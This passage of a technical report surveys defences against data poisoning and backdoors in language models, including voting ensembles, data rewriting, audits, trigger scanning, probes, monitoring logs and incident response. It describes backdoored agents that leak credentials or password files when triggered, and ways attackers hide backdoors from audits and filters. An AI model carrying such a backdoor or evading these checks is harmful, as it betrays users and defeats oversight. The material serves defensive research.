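Dividing 11 trillion tokens among 500 models leaves each with 22 billion. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whereas in the estimate that NIST cites, the whole corpus trains a model with 520 billion. The total cost of training wouldn't rise, since each token goes to only one model. But the developer would have 500 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run all of them to answer each question. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents, the minimum would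 rise to 2,000 models.

Better voting schemes may not change this much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each sample to train several models. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, Levine and Feizi's method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, given a learning algorithm that makes the best use of its data. Large improvements would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

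Assuming that the attacker can change labels but not images helps more, because every model can then safely learn from all the images and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version for this case kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets strong guarantees with far fewer models by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that a single changed label is enough to change its vote. The calculation applies only to sufficiently wide networks. These guarantees would suit a developer who trusts the images but not the annotators, but they don't protect against someone who plants web pages.

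### Guarantees for fine-tuned language models

Voting is more promising in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model can learn a task from few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part, adjusting only a small set of added weights. For the median test question, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the models choose a different valid tool call. For comparison, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at most 90 poisoned examples.

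The 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Measuring how much splitting the data reduced accuracy would require a comparison with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Training and setting up the models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would restore the original speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

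Longer answers are harder to protect. The models vote on one token at a time, and if an attacker can change an early token, the rest of the answer may change too. In a test with 20 models trained on human preferences, ordinary voting guaranteed that roughly the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same despite one poisoned example. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can't force a particular harmful answer. It covered an average of eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples, and more than 20 when the attacker had to succeed on a whole batch of questions at once.

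Voting can also help where no certificate applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data using a published attack, its highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against 20 voting models. With that much poison, almost every part of the data must have contained some, so the result shows only that this attack became much weaker.

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so if it contains a backdoor, they may all inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer. Voting also couldn't stop an attack like Phantom Transfer when the whole dataset is poisoned, because every part would contain the same bias.

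*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a post-training method that gives a probabilistic guarantee without hundreds of models. It limits how likely a few poisoned user preferences are to change the final model. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned preferences, so more honest users make this kind of poisoning harder.

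### Rewriting the data

A developer who rewrites all the training data doesn't have to decide which documents are suspicious. Graf and colleagues tested this on web pages that had already passed quality filters. They planted several kinds of poison, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

| Planted content | Pages where it survived |
|---|---:|
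| Random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions, meant to make a model reveal its own | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

If an attacker planted 250 documents full of random characters, about three would survive rewriting. To get 250 through, the attacker would need to plant around 21,000. Someone planting claims about a brand would need to plant only about 380 to get 250 through, so rewriting makes that attack only slightly harder.

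The poison for harmful answers fell in between, with the answers surviving on 70% of the pages, usually without the trigger. Losing the trigger should prevent most of the backdoor, but the harmful text stays in the training data. The trigger was a meaningless string of letters, which a model is likely to drop when writing good prose. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a company's name, would probably survive more often.

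Rewriting can also introduce poison. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased unrelated text, and a second model trained on the faithful paraphrases picked up the preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A developer who uses a compromised model to clean a dataset could therefore spread the model's bias through every document. So far, the evidence comes mainly from cases where both models are copies of the same one, and results in other cases are mixed. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

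### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers can also restrict how much fine-tuning changes a model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty when the model's predictions drift away from those of the original, then gradually reduces it. The quantity that training minimises is

error on the task + λ × distance from the original model's predictions

where λ starts high and falls as training continues. In tests on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this greatly reduced the transfer of hidden traits and kept most of what the models learned about the task. It worked better than paraphrasing the data or freezing some of the model's layers. The penalty did more good early in training than late.

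With this method, the developer doesn't need to know which trait to prevent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that some other methods require this knowledge. However, a stronger penalty also makes it harder to teach the model anything new, and the method assumes that the original model is clean. The tests used number sequences and written reasoning, so the method may work less well on more varied instruction data.

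### Training on clean data afterwards

Poison in the pretraining data has to survive later training on cleaner data. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. It faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures, and one backdoor that faded faster than another at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer couldn't use these results to decide how much clean training is enough.

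Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning could give models a preference that needs no trigger. They pretrained models of five sizes on data that favoured one of two competing companies, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions and conversations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models did, when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

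| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect, but at lower doses the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 20%. With a hundredth as much poison, it still favoured the attacker's choice by 2.3 points, almost as much as in the table. Differences this small may be noise, because each pair of companies had only 20 test questions.

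The results in the table come from poison that looked like chat transcripts. Removing the conversational labels makes the poison harder to filter, but when the researchers did this, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning. An attacker may therefore have to trade persistence through fine-tuning for a better chance of evading filters.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. After fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data, the backdoor's success rate with 32 attempts per prompt was 92.7% in their 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 600 million. The largest model's rate was already 92.0% after fine-tuning, so the last two stages did not reduce it.

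The rate was low straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of the conversations in the test. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught them the format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss it, even with the right trigger.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Ordinary conversations contain many examples of the kind of answer that Graf and colleagues tested. Clean data may never contain a backdoor's trigger, in which case it doesn't directly train the model to respond to the trigger differently. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. Neither explanation has been tested. The largest model in either study had 4 billion parameters, so it's unclear which trend would hold for leading systems.

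A developer who starts from someone else's model faces a similar problem. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models that made them send a file of passwords to an attacker. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks:

| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
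|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. But when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive clean training much better than this one did.

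Even at 8%, an agent that encountered the trigger 32 times would have a 93% chance of sending the passwords at least once, if each attempt were independent. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it. Developers who don't know the trigger can't measure how much of a backdoor is left, so they can't tell when to stop fine-tuning.

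## Auditing the model, monitoring it and tracing faults back

Poison that looks ordinary in a dataset can have an obvious effect on the finished model. The filters in *Phantom Transfer* missed nearly all of the poisoned samples, but the trained models often named the attacker's target when someone asked for a favourite. However, an auditor who doesn't know the target or the trigger has to find a question that reveals the effect.

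### Why ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors

A benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if its questions contain the trigger, and they are unlikely to contain the triggers that researchers have used. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) hides triggers in the background information an agent receives, such as a user location of Reykjavik or a certain range of internet addresses. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a model whose trigger is the current year can pass standard safety evaluations. Guessing won't work if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens.

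A tester could rerun a benchmark with different dates, places and languages, which might expose some of the simpler triggers. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack called SilentCall, in which an agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. It then sends out login credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning this in its visible answer. A tester who set the clock forward would detect the attack only by also checking which tools the agent used.

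### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the defender has some trusted data, they can train a second model on it and compare the two models' answers to the same questions. This requires only query access to the suspect model, but a clean result covers only the questions asked.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the models' internal activations instead. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and score each one by adding up the difference at every layer:

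score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

One of the researchers' test models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would have a good idea of where to look. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers included a few groups close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups.

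On all eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the backdoor higher than chance. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. The method is weaker against arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, a clean reference model and enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run. The output is a ranking, so some prompts will always be at the top, even for a clean model. Two clean models may also differ in how they refuse harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

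They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't easily hide the backdoor without weakening it. A milder version may be more worrying, because the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. However, the backdoor also misfired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have activated it.

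### Questioning the model

*Phantom Transfer* tested audits that need no access to a model's internals. The researchers asked each model four questions, including what its favourite thing was and who or what it was loyal to. GPT-5 then judged whether anything seemed suspicious. The standard attack made models favour Ronald Reagan all the time, while the backdoor version made them favour Catholicism when a prompt hinted at Reagan.

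| Model | Audits flagged, standard attack | Audits flagged, backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

The audit flagged every model with the standard attack, but it flagged three of the four backdoored models about as rarely as the clean one. None of the four questions mentions Reagan, so the audit can miss a backdoor, just as a benchmark without the trigger can.

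The judge rarely identified what was wrong. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the standard audits of GPT-4.1 and 30% of those of Gemma-3, but never for the other two models. They never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for the backdoored models. The only clean comparison was with Gemma-3, and the published instructions tell the judge that it is auditing Gemma. If the researchers used the same instructions for the GPT models, a model that correctly named its maker could have looked suspicious.

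A flag from the audit was also weak evidence of poisoning. If one model in 100 is poisoned, and the audit flags every poisoned model and 30% of clean ones, a flagged model has only about a 3% chance of being poisoned. A pass would be strong evidence that a model had not been poisoned by the standard attack, but not that it was free of the backdoor.

Two other audits did no better overall. In one, the researchers started the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue. This flagged the backdoored Gemma-3 50% of the time and the backdoored OLMo-2 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the clean model. The other used Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another. Petri's default version gave the clean model 6.4 and the backdoored ones between 6.2 and 7.8 on a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed.

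Auditors can do better with more information. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI auditor the fine-tuning data and the model both before and after training. The auditor caught about half of the models that had been deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 50, while a pass only halves them.

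*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger. The auditor needs permission to train the model and still has to test whether the trigger it outputs works.

### Searching for triggers

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in the US intelligence programme's competitions, especially as models grew. A quicker approach, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, worked best on small models when the auditor had reference models. For large language models, the researchers conclude that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

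Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make the search much smaller by getting the model to reveal parts of its training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Look for strings that recur in the output, since backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
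3. Score pieces of those strings using three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and a trigger makes the output less random and unlike the model's usual answers.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 100% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models. BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 92% and 77% respectively.

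The 41 models came from several model families, but their variety was limited because all had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same output. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The last step also used a different measure of changed behaviour for each type of backdoor. A scanner that looks for repeated sentences might find the right string but fail to detect that it makes the model write insecure code.

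If an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor like the ones in the scanner's main test, a clean scan lowers that estimate to about 0.12%, but it lowers the estimate much less for other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists backdoors with varied outputs as a harder case and recommends the scanner as one component of a broader defence. The scanner also requires the model files, so a customer who can only send queries to a model can't use it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had made and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

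Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the circumstances that activate it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Inspecting internal activations

An auditor with access to the model's internals can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the activations that precede bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, even when the probe's training examples contained no information about the trigger. It warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

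*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models backdoored to switch from English to French or German. But features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off might not disable the backdoor.

A probe can detect a trigger only when the trigger appears in the input. Before release, a clean result means only that none of the test prompts produced suspicious activations. Probes may be more useful after release, when the attacker has to supply the trigger.

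### Removing one trigger may leave others

Training a model to ignore a trigger that an auditor has found may not be enough, because backdoors often respond to more than the original trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that different words could set off harmful responses.

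Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied this in image classifiers. They first measured how the trigger changes a network's internal representation:

d = average representation with the trigger − average representation without it

They then searched for small pixel changes to an image that moved its representation in direction d and produced the attacker's label. Many different changes can cause the same internal shift. A repair may stop the original trigger from causing that shift, but the shift itself still produces the attacker's label.

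They tested two repair methods on CIFAR-10, where an ineffective trigger would produce the attacker's label about 10% of the time:

| Repair method | Success of the original trigger after repair | Success of new triggers after repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

Training the network to ignore the new triggers didn't solve the problem either, because the researchers could usually find more.

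These results probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. The researchers used the repaired model's internals to calculate a new trigger for each image, whereas the original trigger may be a patch that works on any image. Similar searches can also fool networks that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues steer their search in direction d to target the backdoor, but some of its success may still come from weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. Even so, a defender shouldn't treat a model as clean just because the known trigger has stopped working. Reese and colleagues likewise consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

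### What to log once the model is in use

Monitoring can show the defender real triggers if the logs are complete enough. For each request, the logs should include the model version, the whole input, the output and every tool call. The input includes background information such as the date and the user's location, since a trigger may be there rather than in the user's message. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, monitoring tool calls can catch SilentCall, even though the agent's answers look normal.

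*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes two more signals. One is how far a response is in meaning from a set of safe responses. The other is whether the model still gives consistent answers to canary questions, fixed questions that the defender inserts as a check. The test used 40 responses from one model, half of them to prompts with the trigger, so it is weak evidence of how well the signals would work on real traffic, where triggers may be extremely rare.

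False alarms become a problem on a busy service. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for models that write by filling in masked words. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.97 on four backdoored models. Its threshold was set on 50 clean prompts to give a false-positive rate of about 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily queries. Setting a threshold for a much lower rate would require far more than 50 clean prompts.

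Using a language model to judge the outputs may not help. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents and found that automated judges overestimated the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. A monitoring team would need people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Telling poisoning from ordinary drift

A model's average answers can change because its users have changed. For example, a coding assistant may produce more insecure code because more customers are asking about an old programming language. If nobody has changed the model's weights, instructions or other software, its answers to fixed canary questions should stay the same apart from random variation.

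When the change follows an update, the defender can run the same logged queries through the old and new versions. If both versions give similar answers, the queries have probably changed. If the answers differ, the cause is more likely to be in the update.

A defender can look for a backdoor by removing one part of a suspicious query at a time. If deleting a company's name from a file path stops an agent from running a malicious command, the name is probably acting as a trigger. This doesn't prove that anyone planted it, since models also learn accidental shortcuts from clean data.

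Poison that shifts a preference without a trigger is harder to distinguish from drift. The best test may be to retrain without a suspect source and see whether the preference disappears. Even if it does, the source may be one-sided without being malicious.

### Why rare triggers give few observations

Suppose a trigger appears in one query in a million, activates the backdoor half the time, and the monitor recognises 80% of the resulting misbehaviour. The chance that any one query produces a recorded event is

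q = 0.000001 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0000004

and the chance of at least one such event in n queries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Queries | Chance of at least one recorded event |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 million | 33% |
| 7.5 million | 95% |

A pre-release test with 10,000 realistic prompts would almost certainly record no events. In 7.5 million queries, the defender could expect to record about three, along with 375,000 false alarms if the monitor's false-positive rate were 5%.

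Attackers can make triggers rarer by requiring several cues at once. *Lethe* (2025) says this sharply reduces accidental activation. If two words each appear in one query in 1,000, independently of each other, about one query in a million will contain both.

The formula also assumes that triggered queries arrive at random, but an attacker may send none for months and then hundreds in an hour from a single account. A date trigger produces no events until the date arrives and may then affect every query. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence against either attack, and the defender should look for sudden clusters as well as a rise in the average.

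### Tracing an output back to the training data

Once the defender confirms that an output is harmful, they can look for the training samples that caused it. If the audit recovered a trigger, they can search the dataset for it. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which recovers triggers from language models used as classifiers, notes that an accurate trigger makes the training data much easier to clean. The search works best for exact strings and may miss variants.

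Without a trigger, the defender can estimate each sample's influence. The most direct way is to retrain the model without a sample and measure how much less likely the harmful output becomes, but doing this for every sample would cost too much. A common shortcut uses gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error. If g(z) is the gradient for training sample z, g(o) is the gradient for the harmful output and η is the learning rate, then one simple training step on z makes the model's error on that output fall by approximately

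η × g(z) · g(o)

Suppose a model has two parameters, η is 0.1 and g(o) is (2, 1). A sample with gradient (1, 1) lowers the error by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it pushes the model towards the harmful output. A sample with gradient (−1, 2) has no effect, because −2 + 2 = 0.

Estimates of a single sample's influence can be misleading when many poisoned samples have the same effect. If 250 documents have planted a backdoor, removing one leaves 249, and the backdoor may work just as well. In a forensic search, investigators therefore remove whole groups of samples, check whether the harmful behaviour stops, and then divide the responsible group further. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run but takes an extremely large amount of compute for pretraining.

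Khaddaj and colleagues' detector measured how groups of images affected predictions. It usually ranked poisoned images above clean ones, even without a harmful output to start from. But it needed 100,000 trained models per attack, and nobody could train a large language model that many times.

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide some evidence on an approach that needs less computation, which is to match a model's output to the most similar training example. They collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored models and compared them with the fine-tuning data. Among the closer matches, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models had been prompted to repeat their training data, so the experiment tested what they had memorised, but a harmful answer to a real user may look nothing like the samples that caused it.

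Tracing may also fail to find any one sample that caused the fault. In *Phantom Transfer*, the bias comes from faint patterns spread across thousands of harmless answers. The defender may do better to identify who supplied the whole dataset.

### Responding to a confirmed attack

The first step is to stop the harm, usually by switching back to an earlier version of the model. The poison may have entered earlier than expected, so the team should test that version with the known trigger and variations of it. They should also save the affected model, its training data and the logs before changing anything.

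Next, the team uses its source records to quarantine everything from the same supplier, including copies in other datasets. Quarantine is better than immediate deletion because the data is evidence and the supplier may be innocent, for example if someone stole a contractor's account. Experts then examine the samples with the highest influence estimates to confirm which are poisoned.

The safest repair is to retrain from a point before the poisoned data entered. For a fine-tuning attack, this means returning to the original pretrained model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to choose between an expensive new pretraining run and a repair that could leave part of the backdoor working. After retraining, the team should repeat the query that raised the alarm. If the harmful behaviour returns, some of the poison is probably still in the data.

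The confirmed samples also make the next search easier. Suppose a contractor wrote 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, including all 90 of the poisoned ones. Across the whole dataset, 0.9% of examples are poisoned, so at the average rates used earlier for TraceGuard, about one in seven flagged examples would be poisoned. Once the team traces two poisoned examples to this contractor, it can run the same filter on the contractor's work alone, where 18% are poisoned. It would flag about 89 poisoned examples and 22 clean ones, so four out of five flags would be correct.

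Experts could also read all the examples, including those the filter passed, since there are only 500. If they can recognise the poison now that they know what it does, they will have 90 confirmed poisoned examples and 410 confirmed clean ones. The team can use these labels, which it lacked at the start, to measure a filter's recall or as the verified set for a filter like SAGE. It can then search other contractors' work for similar examples.

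These labels come from an attack that the defender noticed. A filter tuned to them may get better at finding that attacker's other samples while missing a different attack completely. The defender should therefore keep some random audits and general monitoring, even if the new filter performs well on the confirmed samples.

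## Combining the layers

Every control described so far misses some attacks, so a defender will usually want several. A control adds more protection when it catches poison that the others miss.

### What a planted comment has to survive

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would get through a whole chain of obstacles. Their method, HALFLIFE, measures the share that gets through each stage and multiplies the results:

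| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---:|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set.

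Multiplying the rates works here because each one is measured only on the pages that passed the previous stage. Multiplying rates measured separately on all pages could give a very different answer, since many pages that fail one filter would also fail the next.

Most of the 186,000 attempts would take almost no resources, because the software would find no comment section and move on. It would post only about 6,300 comments. The number needed in practice is probably higher, because the researchers posted only to their own test sites and counted every page with a comment system as open to attack. Real sites have moderators and spam filters. In a separate count, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

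Each further control multiplies the number of comments the attacker must post. If websites deleted nine in ten planted comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000 instead of 6,300. If the developer rewrote the pages that passed the earlier filters, the 6,300 would rise to about 9,700 for claims about a brand. For random characters, it would rise to more than 500,000, even if they passed those filters as often as ordinary comments do. The attack would still be possible with these controls, and software can post comments in bulk.

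A control stops an attack completely only if it lets nothing through, as happened with online adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages and found no text adverts, because the crawler saves each page before its adverts load. They then loaded 10,000 pages in full and still found no text written by an advertiser. An attacker who bought such adverts would waste their money, however well they wrote the text.

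The 0.13% figure also assumes that the attacker picks pages at random. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker could run them before posting. The researchers tried using this feedback to improve the wording of comments, but it didn't help much, presumably because the filters apply to the whole page and a comment is a small part of it. Choosing better pages might help far more. If an attacker commented only on pages that already pass every filter, and the comments didn't change the result, about 350 comments would be enough. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from knowing the filters.

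### Filters that miss the same poison

Engineers have studied a similar problem in safety-critical software, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the mathematics from that work to intrusion detectors. They argue that probability still applies when attacks are deliberate, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do.

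The same reasoning works for poison. Let a(x) be the chance that filter A misses a poisoned sample of kind x, and b(x) the chance that filter B does. Suppose that for any one kind, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more or less likely. The chance that both miss a random poisoned sample is then the average of a(x) × b(x), which equals

(average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the filters tend to miss the same kinds of poison and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and each filter misses 10% of all poison:

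| What the filters miss | Covariance | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each misses 10% of every kind | 0 | 1% |
| Both miss all of one kind and nothing else | 0.09 | 10% |
| Each misses all of a different kind and nothing else | −0.01 | 0% |

In the middle row, the second filter adds nothing. A defender who knew only the two 10% miss rates couldn't tell which row applied.

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) studies program versions produced by the same process. Here a and b are the same function, so the covariance is its variance, which can't be negative. Failures can be independent only if every input is equally difficult. Running two copies of one detector with different random settings should therefore leave more poison undetected than if their failures were independent, unless all poison is equally hard to find.

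Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. In the TraceGuard tests described earlier, one encoder caught all the poison from one attack and none from another, while a second encoder caught 1% of the poison from the first attack and 99.6% from the second. Each encoder missed about half the poison on average across the two attacks, so if their misses were independent, about 25% would escape both. Removing everything that either encoder flagged would have left about 0.2%, but it would also have discarded more clean data.

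Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used planted faults to estimate this kind of overlap. They put eight faults into each of two railway signalling programs. One group of students looked for the faults by reading the code, and another by running tests. From each group's results on each fault, the researchers calculated how many faults would escape both methods:

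| | Missed by reading | Missed by testing | Both, if independent | Both, calculated fault by fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Program 1 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| Program 2 | 44.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% |

The methods complemented each other in the second program. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of code readers missed. Reading was the better method on its own, but having two people read the code would still leave 25.3% of the faults undetected. The best pair of filters may therefore not be the two that perform best individually.

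*Phantom Transfer* shows how much the value of a second filter can vary. On one published attack, which uses innocent-looking text about Israeli dishes, a word-frequency filter caught none of the poison and a language-model judge caught all of it. On the paper's own pro-UK dataset, the same two filters caught 5.4% and 5.8%. Even with no overlap between the samples they flagged, together they would have missed about 89% of the poison.

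### Why averages hide successful attacks

An attacker usually makes many poisoned samples using the same design, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss others. This happened to TraceGuard with one of the four attacks in the mixed corpus described earlier.

Suppose two filters together miss 1% of poison on average, and an attacker plants 1,000 samples. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of getting through, about ten will, which is too few for most of the attacks in this report. But the filters could have the same average if they caught every sample from 99 attack designs in 100 and missed every sample from the other one. An attacker who happened to use that design would get all 1,000 samples through.

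An adaptive attacker who can run copies of both filters can test designs until one passes. If one design in 100 passes both, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated designs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Keeping one of the filters secret would make this search harder. Adding a third filter that relies on different evidence would also help, because a design would have to pass that filter too.

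### What extra filters cost in clean data

False positives accumulate too. If three filters each flag 5.4% of clean samples, which was TraceGuard's average, and their errors are independent, the share flagged by at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.054)³ = 15.3%

If all three detectors flagged the same clean samples, the loss of clean data would be only 5.4%. Such overlap may be common, since many detectors look for unusual material. It would reduce the total loss but concentrate it on minority languages and rare subjects.

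A defender can save clean data by removing only samples that several filters flag. Suppose 90 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and each of three independent filters has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%:

| Remove an example if it is flagged by | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One particular filter | 18 | 535 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1,520 |
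| At least two | 9 | 84 |
| All three | 44 | 2 |

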